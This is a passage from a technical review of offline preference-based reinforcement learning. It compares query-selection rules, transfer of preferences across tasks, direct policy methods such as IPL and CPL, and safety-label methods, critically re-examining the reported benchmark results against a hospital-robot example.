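| Selection rule | Maze2D-Umaze | Maze2D-Medium | HalfCheetah, random data | Flow-Merge | Kitchen-Complete |
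|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 78.2 | 71.6 | 96.1 | 110.1 | 79.6 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 93.5 | 86.4 | 113.7 | 89.0 | 105.0 |
| Ensemble, information gain | 89.2 | 71.0 | 100.6 | 92.1 | 158.8 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 88.0 | 52.6 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 48.5 |
| Dropout, information gain | 61.3 | 44.4 | 91.7 | 84.2 | 65.4 |

In their table, ensemble disagreement outperformed random queries on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, Flow-Merge, a simulation of traffic joining a motorway, random queries beat every other rule. They recommend ensemble disagreement in their discussion, but write there that it outperformed random queries on all five tasks.

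The advantage on the other tasks is also less reliable than it looks, since each score averages only three training runs. When Shin and colleagues used an average that gives less weight to the best and worst runs, disagreement's lead over random queries shrank from 15 points to 1 on Maze2D-Medium and from 18 to 2 on HalfCheetah. The ranking also depended on the offline algorithm. With CQL in place of advantage-weighted regression, disagreement scored 54.8 on Maze2D-Umaze, random queries 87.0, and information gain from an ensemble 100.4.

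Answers from real people did not clearly support the rule either. In the six-person pilot study, 15 randomly chosen answers from one participant led to an average score of 119.75, slightly above the 117.25 for answers chosen by disagreement. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the small pool of answers per person, which left few to choose from. In their HalfCheetah tests, disagreement helped most after 50 initial random pairs. They suggest that 25 pairs were too few to train an ensemble that could pick good questions, and that 100 were enough to learn a good reward without careful selection.

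### Why a more accurate reward can lead to a worse policy

On Flow-Merge, choosing questions by disagreement produced a more accurate reward function than choosing them at random. After ten rounds, it predicted 88.1% of the annotator's answers on unseen pairs, compared with 84.1% for random questions. But the policy trained on it was worse than the one from random questions. On Maze2D-Umaze, the two reward functions were equally accurate after five rounds, at about 82%, but the policy from disagreement scored 15 points higher. Chance may explain part of this mismatch between reward accuracy and policy performance, but there is also a systematic reason.

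Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *OPRIDE*. In some state, two actions end the episode, with unknown rewards anywhere from −1 to 1. Two other actions have a known reward of 0 and lead to states with high returns. A rule that selects queries by reward uncertainty would have the annotator compare the two actions that end the episode. The answer makes the reward function more accurate but cannot change the best policy, which takes neither of them. In the hospital example, the annotator could likewise spend time ranking different kinds of collision without changing the best policy.

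Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* and demonstrated it in online learning. In their simplest test, a program has to move across a 10-by-10 square to a goal. Random selection and selection by disagreement both tended to pick segments from places the current policy no longer visited. The policy learned faster when they asked only about segments from its most recent trips.

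They then added this rule to an existing method and tested the combined method on six locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with a program answering the questions. It outperformed two methods that select questions by disagreement. The combined method also trained more often on recent experience and cut each labelled segment into shorter ones, so the choice of questions accounts for only part of the gain. But performance on the locomotion tasks fell when they took 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole history instead of the latest trips.

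An offline learner cannot copy this rule directly, because its policy never acts during training and so has no recent trips. It can instead use values, as OPRIDE does, or a learned model of the environment to estimate which behaviour matters to a good policy.

### Comparing values instead of rewards

OPRIDE (offline preference-based reinforcement learning via in-dataset exploration) asks the questions that are most informative about the best policy. It trains two reward networks on the answers so far and runs an offline algorithm, IQL, with each. This produces two value functions, V₁ and V₂, which estimate the return that a good policy could expect from a given point onwards. From the recorded segments, it then selects the pair A and B with the largest

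|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|

Suppose V₁ gives a corridor trip 8 and a trip through a ward 4, while V₂ gives them 5 and 7. The pair scores |(8 − 5) − (4 − 7)| = 6. V₁ rates the corridor trip 4 points higher than the ward trip and V₂ rates it 2 points lower, so the annotator's answer will be evidence against one of them. If V₁ instead gave the trips 9 and 8 and V₂ gave them 4 and 3, the score would be |(9 − 4) − (8 − 3)| = 0. The value functions would differ by 5 points on each trip, but both would rate the corridor trip 1 point higher, so no answer could help decide between them.

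This rule avoids the useless question in the example above. Both value functions give the starting state almost the same value, because the best action there leads to the high-return states whatever the uncertain rewards turn out to be. After each answer, OPRIDE retrains the reward networks and the value functions before it chooses the next pair.

Its second component deals with errors in the finished reward function. With only ten answers, these errors can be large, and an offline algorithm will exploit any reward that is too high. OPRIDE labels the whole dataset with the average of the two networks' predictions and then trains the policy. In each training batch, it finds the 30% of transitions whose Q-value estimates vary most across the ensemble and lowers their discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7. If such a transition has a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 10, its target drops from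 9.9 to 7. The lower discount makes training more pessimistic only when future values are positive. For a state worth −10, it would raise the target from −9.9 to −7. Yang and colleagues' theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which rules this out, but a user with negative rewards would have to shift them first.

They also prove a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. Without constants and logarithms, it is

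√(C / (N(1 − γ)²)) + √(κd / (K(1 − γ)))

N is the size of the dataset, K is the number of answers, and C grows as the dataset covers the best policy less well. The symbol d measures how complicated the possible reward functions are, and κ measures how far the preference curve departs from a straight line. A larger dataset reduces only the first term, and more answers reduce only the second, which halves when K quadruples. The proof applies to an idealised algorithm that collects fresh trajectories from the policies it compares. For recorded trajectories, Yang and colleagues add a third term, which also depends on coverage. The bound doesn't imply that ten answers are enough, so that claim needs support from experiments.

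### What ten questions achieved

Yang and colleagues ran most of these experiments on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. For each task, they recorded 1,000 trajectories. A hand-written controller with added noise produced 50 of them, and a version of it that chose a random action 80% of the time produced the rest. They allowed each method ten questions to a simulated annotator about segments of 50 steps, and then trained its policy with IQL.

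OPRIDE averaged 67.3 on the ten tasks in its main comparison (the paper prints 65.3, which does not match the average of its rows). The closest competitor, an earlier method called Information Directed Reward Learning, averaged 57, the Preference Transformer 31, and OPRL with ensemble disagreement 30. Across all 24 tasks in the appendix, OPRIDE averaged 61 and Information Directed Reward Learning 53, with OPRIDE scoring higher on 21 of the tasks. On six AntMaze datasets, OPRIDE's lead was smaller, at 57 to 53.

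Yang and colleagues say their work differs from earlier work mainly in its focus on the best policy. But Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite Information Directed Reward Learning as evidence for the same strategy of narrowing down the candidate policies. If Pace and colleagues are right, the results favour that strategy in general, and OPRIDE's particular rule accounts for the smaller increase from 57 to 67.

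A further experiment tested OPRIDE's two components separately on seven tasks. The Preference Transformer averaged 46. With random questions and the variable discount, the average rose to 58. Choosing the questions by disagreement between reward networks did not raise it further (57), but choosing them by value differences raised it to 83. About two thirds of that last improvement came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping an object, where the other versions had mostly failed.

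The discount rule has weaker support. Yang and colleagues report that lowering the discount works better than penalising uncertain rewards. But their scores for the reward penalty are identical to those of a version that also picked its questions at random, so the comparison changes two things at once. The results also depend on the settings. On a bin-picking task, the score was 93 when the lower discount applied to 30% of transitions, but 71 at 10% and 73 at 50%. On all four tasks where Yang and colleagues varied the settings, the ones they chose were the best they tried. A hospital with only its logs could not tune the settings this way.

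Ten answers were too few on some tasks and made little difference on others. Using 20 instead raised the score for hammering a nail from 50 to 76, and using 100 raised it only to 80. On an object-pushing task, IQL with a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5, almost as much as OPRIDE's 59.1. OPRL scored 10.6 on the same task, so a badly learned reward can be worse than a reward of zero everywhere.

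In one experiment, fifteen human evaluators with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games. OPRIDE scored highest in every game. In Breakout it scored 257, compared with 154 for Information Directed Reward Learning. With up to 750 answers per game, the experiment provides little evidence about learning from ten human answers. Yang and colleagues also say that OPRIDE's rule selected the questions. If the other methods trained on the same answers, the results do not compare ways of choosing questions.

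### Asking about imagined behaviour

OPRIDE can only ask about behaviour that someone recorded. If no logged trip resembles what a good policy would do, none of the available questions will be very informative. Pace and colleagues address this with Sim-OPRL, which asks about simulated trips:

1. Train several transition models on the logs. Where their predictions differ, the logs say little about what would happen.
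2. Train several reward networks on the answers so far.
3. For each reward network, find the policy that does best inside the learned model, with a penalty for entering places where the transition models differ.
4. Run these candidate policies in the model, and show the annotator the two resulting trajectories whose predicted comparison varies most between the reward networks.
5. When the budget runs out, train a final policy with penalties for both kinds of uncertainty.

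When choosing questions, Sim-OPRL is pessimistic about dynamics and optimistic about rewards. The penalty in step 3 keeps it from asking about trips that the robot may be unable to make. It does not penalize uncertain rewards, because the annotator's answers can resolve that uncertainty. If one reward network rates a shortcut through the ward highly and another rates it poorly, Sim-OPRL should show the shortcut to the annotator, although the same uncertainty counts against the shortcut in the final policy.

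Pace and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final policy's shortfall is at most

ε_T + 2κ√((c / K) · log(…))

Here ε_T is the loss from errors in the transition model, c is a constant, and the logarithm depends on how complicated the reward functions are. The corresponding bound for OPRL multiplies the second term by a factor that grows when the recorded trajectories cover the best policy poorly. Sim-OPRL avoids this factor because it generates the trajectories it needs, although coverage still affects ε_T. The proof assumes that the models can represent the true rewards and dynamics, and that the annotator's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

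To get within ε of the best policy, the method needs a number of answers on the order of

log(1/δ) / (ε − ε_T)²

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For example, suppose the hospital will accept a shortfall of 20 points. If errors in the transition model account for 5 of them, the denominator is 15² = 225. If they account for 15, it is 5² = 25, and the hospital needs nine times as many answers. Good logs can therefore save the annotator's time. If ε_T alone exceeds 20, the bound gives no assurance that any number of answers will be enough.

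Pace and colleagues counted the questions needed to get within 20 points of the best return, on a scale of 0 to 100. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, Sim-OPRL needed 225 on average and OPRL with uncertainty-based selection needed 642. The gap was smaller in two navigation tasks and HalfCheetah, where Sim-OPRL needed 41 to 50 questions and OPRL needed 53 to 71. In a small artificial problem, Sim-OPRL needed 4 and OPRL needed 30. A method that could try its policies in the real environment needed fewer questions than Sim-OPRL in most tasks, including 75 for sepsis, so errors in the learned model increase the number of questions needed.

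These experiments do not test whether people can judge imagined trips. A model of the hospital robot might predict only positions, speeds and battery levels. The annotator would then watch a dot on a floor plan, and could see that the robot passed close to a bed but not that it startled the patient. The model may also be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. If it predicts that the robot can drive through a door that is locked, the annotator may sensibly prefer that trip, and the answer then raises the reward of something that cannot happen. A clinician shown a synthetic patient might notice that two vital signs do not fit together, but the method cannot record that objection. The penalty for uncertain dynamics should reduce these problems, but only where the transition models differ, and it won't help where they all make the same mistake.

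Imagined trips have a practical advantage in medicine. Pace and colleagues point out that hospitals carefully control access to patient data, so they may prefer to show experts synthetic cases instead of real records.

### Pairs that are too similar to judge

A real annotator may see no difference between two segments. Selecting pairs by disagreement can make this more common, since the networks can easily rank two almost identical corridor runs differently. The annotator then either guesses, which adds noise, or skips the question, which wastes the time spent watching.

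*CLARIFY* (2025) describes a method for finding clearer pairs. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent each segment as a point and to place clearly different segments far apart. A simulated annotator that skipped unclear pairs answered between 47% and 76% of the method's questions, depending on the task. This was a higher share than for the methods it was compared with, and in most tasks the resulting policies were also better. In a small test with people, who gave 20 answers per run and could skip unclear pairs, the method's questions were again clearer than those of the alternatives.

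A useful question has to be easy for the person to answer but have an answer that the reward networks can't yet predict with confidence, like the choice between a fast trip close to a patient and a slow trip at a distance. A person can easily compare a delivery with a collision, but any half-trained reward network already predicts the answer, so asking about that pair adds little.

Building ranked lists instead of asking about separate pairs can also save effort. LiRE, which Choi and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds a ranking through a sequence of comparisons. Suppose an annotator has ranked nine segments and sees a tenth. Comparing it with the middle one rules out about half of the positions, and at most four comparisons find its place. Ranking ten segments this way takes at most 25 comparisons and, if the annotator's preferences are consistent, gives the order of all 45 pairs. But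 one wrong answer can put a segment in the wrong half of the list and reverse several pairs.

In Yang and colleagues' tests on ten Meta-World tasks, LiRE averaged 61, compared with 67 for OPRIDE and 31 for the Preference Transformer. LiRE beat OPRIDE on only one task, a form of robot soccer. The two methods could in principle be combined, by using a rule like OPRIDE's to pick the segments that go into LiRE's list.

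### Reusing preferences from earlier tasks

All of these methods start from scratch on each new task. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*PrefO2O*, 2026) try to carry people's preferences over from earlier tasks so that the new task needs no labels. For each earlier task, they collected 100 comparisons from graduate students and staff with some experience in robotic manipulation. By default, the method learned from two or three earlier tasks.

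PrefO2O first trains a network that summarises each segment as a short list of numbers. It represents a pair by the difference between the two summaries, compresses that difference, and trains the result to be similar across tasks while still predicting people's answers. On the new task, it matches each unlabelled pair with labelled pairs from the earlier tasks using optimal transport, which matches two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. It then predicts the label from a weighted average of the matched pairs' labels. If 80% of the weight falls on earlier pairs whose first segment won, PrefO2O predicts that the first segment wins, with a confidence of 0.8. It lowers this confidence for pairs unlike any in the earlier data. If its reconstruction error for a pair is twice the average for earlier pairs, it multiplies the confidence by e⁻²,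 or 0.14, so the label has little influence on the reward.

The name stands for "offline to online", and only the first stage is offline. The policy for the new task learns by acting in the environment, so a hospital that has only logs could not use the method without changing it. The reward network also keeps adjusting to the predicted labels as new behaviour comes in.

Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks and a walking task. They report that it clearly outperformed earlier transfer methods, and that success rates fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points when the preferences came from a different type of robot. They also say that it matches or exceeds methods trained with real human feedback, but most of that claim is based on comparison with a baseline that learned from labels a program derived from the true reward. Only one competing method received human labels on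 the new task. It received 100 labels, was designed for far more training data, and did poorly throughout.

After being trained in simulation and transferred to a real robot arm, PrefO2O policies stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and placed objects in a container in 6 of 10. An earlier transfer method succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at stacking and 1 of 10 at placing. With ten attempts per task, the success rates are rough estimates, but the difference between the methods is large.

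The preferences that carry over appear to be fairly general. When Wang and colleagues examined the learned representation, the direction that separated preferred from rejected segments was associated with steady progress towards the object and, to a lesser degree, with direct paths and smooth movement. People want these things in almost any manipulation task. The method cannot transfer a preference that none of the earlier tasks involved, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Comparisons from a warehouse could teach the hospital's robot to drive smoothly and directly, but someone at the hospital would still have to tell it to keep away from patients.

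## Learning a policy from preferences without a separate reward function

The methods described so far turn people's answers into a reward for every step and then train a policy on those rewards. Direct methods use the answers to train the policy or its Q-values, without a separate reward function.

One reason to learn a policy without a separate reward function is that a policy exploits errors in a learned reward. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) describes how these errors pass from the reward network to the critic and then to the policy. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) adds that a single number per step may not be enough to express what the annotator liked.

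Two-stage methods also take more work to train and tune. A typical one has up to four networks: a reward network, two critics and a policy. The reward network underfits if it is trained too briefly and overfits if it is trained too long, so someone has to decide when to stop. Choosing well usually requires extra human answers that the network has not trained on.

### Q-values that imply a reward

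Inverse Preference Learning, or IPL, rearranges the Bellman equation. If V(s′) is the value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states, the reward is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

For a given policy, every set of Q-values therefore implies exactly one reward function. In the earlier segment, the robot drives along a corridor, passes close to a patient and hands over a parcel. If these three steps have Q-values of 8.1, 9 and 10 and lead to states with values of 9, 10 and 0, then with γ = 0.9 the implied rewards are 0, 0 and 10. If the annotator rejects this segment and training lowers the Q-value of the close pass to 8.5, the implied reward for that step falls to −0.5.

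IPL puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry model and trains the Q-network to predict the annotator's answers. It alternates this step with an ordinary offline update of V, which also uses the unlabelled logs. It then trains the policy with advantage-weighted regression, as in OPRL.

The answers alone do not determine the Q-values, because they do not fix the overall level of the rewards. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to the value of a trip that never ends. Q-values could therefore keep growing without making the predictions worse. IPL prevents this with a penalty on the average squared implied reward. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty, the score fell from 74 to 10 on one Hopper dataset and from 60 to 5 on one Walker2d dataset. The penalty also pulls the implied rewards of steps that nobody compared towards 0, which keeps the Q-value of each such step close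 to the discounted value of the next state.

Hejna and Sadigh prove that, under suitable conditions, IPL converges to the best policy for the reward function that fits the answers under this penalty. A two-stage method with the same penalty would have the same target policy. IPL therefore needs one fewer network, but it does not solve the credit problem. If the answers give a lucky gamble too much credit, the implied reward will too. The implied reward also keeps changing while the policy learns, and Hejna and Sadigh report that this sometimes makes training unstable.

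### Answers as judgements of regret

IPL still assumes that people judge segments by adding up rewards. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that they judge by regret, which is how far each action falls short of the best one available. Suppose a task gives a reward only at the goal, and neither of two segments reaches it. Their total rewards are equal, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either segment, even if the robot moves toward the goal in one and away from it in the other. The regret model predicts that people prefer the segment in which the robot moves toward the goal.

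The negative of the regret is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where both values belong to the best policy. Contrastive Preference Learning, or CPL, gets from advantages to a policy in three steps:

1. Score each segment by the discounted sum of its advantages, and put the scores into the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. Assume that the best policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, with strength α. A known result for such policies says that π(a|s) = exp(A(s, a)/α), so A(s, a) = α log π(a|s).
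3. Replace each advantage in the score with α log π(a|s).

The score of a segment is then

α · Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

and the loss is the usual logistic loss. It contains no reward, Q-value or V, so ordinary supervised training can minimise it. Since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, nobody can add a constant to all the advantages, and the problem that IPL's penalty solves does not arise.

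In this example, two segments have two steps each, and α and γ both equal 1. Both segments start with the same corridor step, which the policy takes with probability 0.6. The robot then slows down next to a patient's bed in segment A and speeds past it in segment B. The annotator prefers A. The table shows the loss for three policies that differ only in what they do next to the bed. "Other" is an action that is not in the logs.

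| Slow, fast, other | Score of A | Score of B | P(A preferred) | Loss | Loss with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | −1.20 | −2.12 | 71% | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | −0.87 | −2.81 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 0.05, 0.02, 0.93 | −3.51 | −4.42 | 71% | 0.34 | 1.54 |

In the first row, the score of A is log 0.6 + log 0.5 = −1.20. Moving from the first policy to the second lowers the loss, as it should. But the third policy has the same loss as the first, although it nearly always takes the unrecorded action, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the slow and fast probabilities. This is another case of the offline problem of unfamiliar actions, which Hejna and colleagues address by multiplying the score of the rejected segment by a number λ between 0 and 1. The loss of the third policy is then twice that of the first, as the last column shows. The change is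 a form of pessimism because it favors policies that keep their probability on recorded actions.

Direct preference optimisation, a common way of training language models on human preferences, is the special case of CPL in which both segments are one step long and start from the same state.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy if it has unlimited answers and people follow the regret model. Following that model is demanding. CPL does not predict where an action leads, so the annotator's judgement has to take the long-term consequences into account. The annotator's answers also should not depend on luck. In the earlier gamble example, a lucky gamble and an unlucky one involve the same decision and so have the same regret, but most people would probably prefer the lucky one. The method also assumes that the designer knows how much the annotator discounts the future.

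CPL takes less compute to train. When the policy learned from camera images, CPL used 2.1 million parameters and took 10.2 hours on one graphics card, compared with 9.6 million parameters and 16.5 hours for a two-stage method.

### Finding the preferred behaviour in a learned space

Offline preference-guided policy optimisation (OPPO), from Kang and colleagues, first learns to reproduce everything in the logs and then uses preferences to decide what to reproduce. An encoder compresses each trajectory into a list of numbers, z, and the policy learns to recreate the trajectory from its z. The preferences train a further point, z\*, to lie closer to preferred trajectories than to rejected ones. The loss for one comparison is

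max(distance from z\* to the preferred − distance from z\* to the rejected + margin, 0)

With a margin of 1, distances of 2 and 5 give a loss of 0, while distances of 4 and 3.5 give a loss of 1.5. The comparisons also train the encoder, so that trajectories people judge differently move apart. After training, the robot runs the policy with z set to z\*. On the three Hopper datasets, OPPO averaged a score of 94 with 50,000 simulated answers, 85 with 1,000 and 84 with 500.

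DPPO (direct preference-based policy optimisation), which An and colleagues introduced in 2023, first trains a network to predict which of two whole segments the annotator would prefer. The network doesn't assign rewards to individual steps. DPPO then trains a single policy with a contrastive loss, much like CPL's, that favours the actions in preferred segments. Unlike OPPO, DPPO has a learned model of the annotator and no space of behaviours.

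FB-PbRL, a method from June 2026, does more of its learning before it receives any labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* builds it on forward-backward representations, which describe where actions lead. Suppose an action, followed by a certain policy, leads to 2.5 discounted visits to the corridor and 0.8 to the delivery point. If the reward is 10 for each visit to the delivery point and 0 for the corridor, the Q-value is 8. If the delivery reward is still 10 but each corridor visit has a reward of −1, the Q-value is 5.5. Once a program has learned the discounted visit counts, it can calculate the Q-value for any reward function.

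Two networks store this information compactly. The backward network B turns each state into a vector, and the forward network F turns a state, an action and a task vector z into another vector. The product of the two vectors approximates the discounted visits. The task vector stands for a reward function, and the Q-value is F(s, a, z) · z. During pre-training, the program draws many different task vectors and learns a policy for each. This produces a family of policies but doesn't determine which one people want.

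The preferences then pick out a task vector. The method averages B over the states of each segment, which gives a vector b⁺ for the preferred segment and b⁻ for the other, and minimises

−log [exp(z · b⁺) / (exp(z · b⁺) + exp(z · b⁻))]

If the networks stay fixed, this search involves only a few hundred numbers and has no misleading local minima. With 2,000 simulated answers per task, the search alone averaged 422 out of 1,000 on 16 simulated tasks. Adjusting the networks and the policy around the chosen vector raised the average to 701. The method failed where the logs had little data. In one maze, the recorded behaviour rarely visited the bottom-right room, and the method scored 6 when the goal was there, compared with 598 to 927 for the other three goals.

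On four tasks with a four-legged robot, cutting the number of answers from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. Performance also declined gradually on four walking tasks. With fewer than 500 answers, the method performed slightly worse than a competing method that received the true reward for 10,000 steps.

The tests with real people were smaller. With 200 human comparisons, FB-PbRL pressed a button with a robot arm in 71% of attempts, compared with 70% for LiRE, the method that builds ranked lists, and 50% for DPPO. With 100 comparisons on the pen-twirling task, FB-PbRL scored 70 on the human dataset and 89 on the cloned one, while DPPO scored 76 and 75. The pen results are weak evidence about learning from preferences, because between 55% and 60% of the human answers contradicted the task's true reward and the recorded behaviour in these datasets already scores about as well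 as the trained policies.

### Separate answers about safety

An annotator may prefer a robot's trip because it was fast, even though the robot came too close to a patient, so a single comparison can hide a conflict between speed and safety. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) therefore ask annotators both which of two segments does the task better and whether each segment is safe. Their method, PreSa, dates from December 2025 and trains a policy on both kinds of answer without a reward or cost function.

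For the comparisons, PreSa uses a version of CPL that measures the policy against a reference policy, which imitates the logs. For the safety labels, it scores each segment by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy than under the reference policy. It then compares this score with the average over all segments:

P(label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−y · (score − average score)))

Here y is 1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one. A safe segment that scores 3 above the average gets a probability of 0.95, and an unsafe segment with the same score gets 0.05. PreSa minimises the preference loss while requiring the average of these probabilities to reach a threshold, typically 0.9 or 0.95. A multiplier sets the weight of this safety condition, rising while the average is below the threshold and falling once it is above.

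The condition applies only to the logged segments, not to the new policy's own trips. Gong and colleagues prove that a policy that meets it on a large dataset will nearly meet it on further segments from the same source. They conclude that such a policy will remain safe when deployed, but the proof does not cover new situations the policy may steer the robot into.

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on 38 simulated tasks, with 10,000 simulated comparisons for each. The benchmark divides a policy's safety cost by the permitted amount, so a value up to 1 counts as safe. PreSa was safe on 31 tasks. A two-stage method that learned reward and cost functions was safe on 12, although it earned higher average rewards in all three groups of tasks. In SafetyGym, the largest group, PreSa's average cost over all 21 tasks was 1.23, above the limit. The main results table shows only ten of these tasks and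 gives an average of 0.78.

Comparisons between unsafe segments were useful. Removing every pair whose preferred segment was unsafe lowered the average reward on eight tasks from 0.41 to 0.05 and raised the average cost from 0.81 to 1.77.

The PreSa paper also trains policies on human answers for two simulated driving tasks. People who did not know which method had produced each trip rated 85% of PreSa's trips as safe, compared with 77% for CPL trained on overall preferences and 63% for the two-stage method. Each method was judged on 30 trips per task, so PreSa's lead over CPL is about five trips out of 60. Asking people about safety separately may well help, but about one in seven of PreSa's trips was still not rated safe, which would be too many for a hospital robot.

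### Are two stages really worse?

Most comparisons between direct and two-stage methods change several things at once. Hejna and Sadigh came closest to a controlled test. They compared IPL with a two-stage method that used a standard reward network, giving both the same human answers, logs, offline algorithm (IQL) and settings, and training both on random shorter pieces of the labelled segments. Over eight locomotion and robot-arm datasets, the two-stage method averaged 83.7 and IPL 79.2. Most of the gap comes from one Hopper dataset. Without it, the averages are 81.0 and 79.9. IPL scored higher on only two of the eight datasets, but its results varied less between training runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8, compared with 8.2 for the two-stage method.

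In Kim and colleagues' original experiments, the standard reward network averaged only 68 on these datasets. Careful tuning and the shorter pieces added 16 points, more than three times the difference between IPL and the two-stage method. This supports the complaint that reward networks are hard to tune, but it also means that a direct method can look better only because the method it is compared with was badly tuned.

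Hejna and Sadigh's tests on five robot-arm tasks, with simulated answers, do not suggest that overfitted reward networks are the main problem. If they were, direct methods should have their largest advantage when labels are scarce, but with 500 comparisons IPL averaged 41 and the two-stage method 44. With 4,000 comparisons, IPL averaged 63 and the two-stage method 60. IPL's largest lead, 55 to 46 with 2,000 comparisons, came mostly from one task on which the two-stage method did unusually badly.

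The evidence for CPL is more favourable but depends on the simulated annotator. CPL beat a two-stage method on five of six robot-arm tasks when the policies received the robot's state as numbers. With camera images and one comparison for every two segments, the two methods were about equal. The preferences came from a program that followed the regret model, which CPL also assumes, using the values of a policy that succeeded every time and had trained partly by acting in the simulator. Hejna and colleagues argue that such preferences should help the two-stage method too, because learning the advantage as if it were a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. CPL's lead was largest when the program compared every possible pair of segments, which for 2,500 segments means about three million comparisons, far more than people could make.

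CPL's results with real answers were mixed. On the four locomotion datasets that Kim and colleagues labelled, it averaged 85, compared with 80 for a standard reward network and 88 for the Preference Transformer, which are both two-stage methods. CPL was clearly the best on one Hopper dataset, where it scored 109 and the other two scored 89 and 87. On one Walker2d dataset it scored only 48, while the others scored 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the person who labelled the Walker2d data followed fixed rules instead of judging by regret. Because each dataset had only 100 to 500 answers, they also had to train a DPPO-style network to predict answers for further pairs, so CPL had two stages as well, although the first did not produce a reward.

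Kang and colleagues compared OPPO with a Decision Transformer, a similar policy network, trained on a learned reward. OPPO averaged 80 over nine locomotion datasets, and the Decision Transformer averaged 76. OPPO's lead came from the three Hopper datasets, and the Decision Transformer did slightly better on the other six. With preference labels from people, OPPO averaged 92 on the eight datasets that Hejna and Sadigh used, well above their tuned two-stage method. However, the two studies used different policy networks, so OPPO's higher score may not be due to the absence of a reward function.

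In a later comparison, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, the two-stage method OPRL outscored the older direct methods OPPO and DPPO. OPRL averaged 375 across the paper's 16 tasks, compared with 273 for OPPO and 192 for DPPO. All three had 2,000 simulated answers, but only OPRL could choose its questions, as OPRIDE does.

FB-PbRL beat all three. In the same paper, a version with the same pre-training but a separate reward network averaged 617 over 12 of the tasks, compared with 754 for FB-PbRL and 387 for OPRL. The version with a reward network therefore kept nearly two thirds of the lead over OPRL, which suggests that pre-training was the larger cause. The rest of the lead is not clear evidence against learned rewards, because FB-PbRL in effect fits a very simple reward function to features that it has already learned from the unlabelled logs. Its derivation assumes that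 the reward is a weighted sum of the features in B, and under its other assumptions the task vector is the list of weights.

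## Asking whether the recorded or the learned action is better

TD3+BC pulls the policy towards the recorded action even if that action was a detour. If a logged trip took the corridor at a junction and the half-trained policy would take the loading dock, someone who knows the hospital could say which is better. Their answer avoids the credit problem of segment comparisons, and it concerns the kind of action whose value an offline critic is most likely to estimate wrongly.

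*Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action Preference Query* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes Offline-with-Action-Preferences (OAP), which trains a policy using answers about whether the recorded or the learned action is better. OAP is meant to replace online fine-tuning, in which an offline-trained policy acts in the environment for a limited time to correct its value estimates.

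### How an answer changes the policy

OAP starts as ordinary TD3+BC. In the main experiments, training lasts a million steps and includes a round of questions every 100,000 steps:

1. For every recorded state, compute the squared distance between the recorded action and the action the current policy would take.
2. Pick the 10,000 states with the widest gaps, giving priority to states that have not come up before, and ask the annotator which of the two actions is better in each.
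3. Train a network called RankNet on all the answers so far.
4. Use RankNet to choose between the recorded and the learned action in every other state.
5. Continue training, with the preferred action ã in place of the recorded one.

RankNet is a standard method for learning to rank. Here it amounts to a Bradley–Terry model that scores each action in a state. OAP uses only which action scores higher, not the size of the difference.

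The policy then maximises, on average over the dataset,

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − ã)²

This is the TD3+BC formula with ã as the target. For example, suppose a logged trip steered at −0.5 and the current policy would steer at 0.3. The critic values the actions at 8 and 10, and λ is 0.3125. The two possible answers give these scores:

| Answer | ã | Score of the recorded action | Score of the learned action |
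|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded action is better | −0.5 | 2.5 | 3.125 − 0.64 = 2.485 |
| The learned action is better | 0.3 | 2.5 − 0.64 = 1.86 | 3.125 |

Plain TD3+BC would compute the first row without asking anyone. An answer favouring the recorded action therefore changes nothing in that state, although it helps train RankNet. An answer favouring the learned action turns a near tie into a clear lead.

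The annotator cannot veto an action either, because the answers do not change the Q-values. In the earlier TD3+BC example, an untried action's estimated Q-value of 15 outweighed the penalty. It would do so here too, even after the annotator had rejected the action.

If the annotator prefers the learned action, the policy can also move further than the annotator approved. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 11 to steering at 0.6. This action scores 2.23 when the target is the recorded action, but 3.35 when the target is 0.3, which is higher than the score for 0.3. The next round would compare 0.6 with the recorded −0.5, not with 0.3. If 0.6 is better than −0.5 but worse than 0.3, a correct answer would move the target from 0.3 to 0.6.

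### What the answers achieved

Yang and colleagues compared OAP with TD3+BC alone and with TD3+BC followed by 100,000 steps of online fine-tuning. The average D4RL scores over five training runs were:

| Datasets | Offline only | Online fine-tuning | OAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (12) | 56.4 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| AntMaze (6) | 24.6 | 22.6 | 48.6 |
| Pen twirling (2) | 70.5 | 72.9 | 87.4 |
| All 20 | 48.3 | 52.0 | 62.2 |

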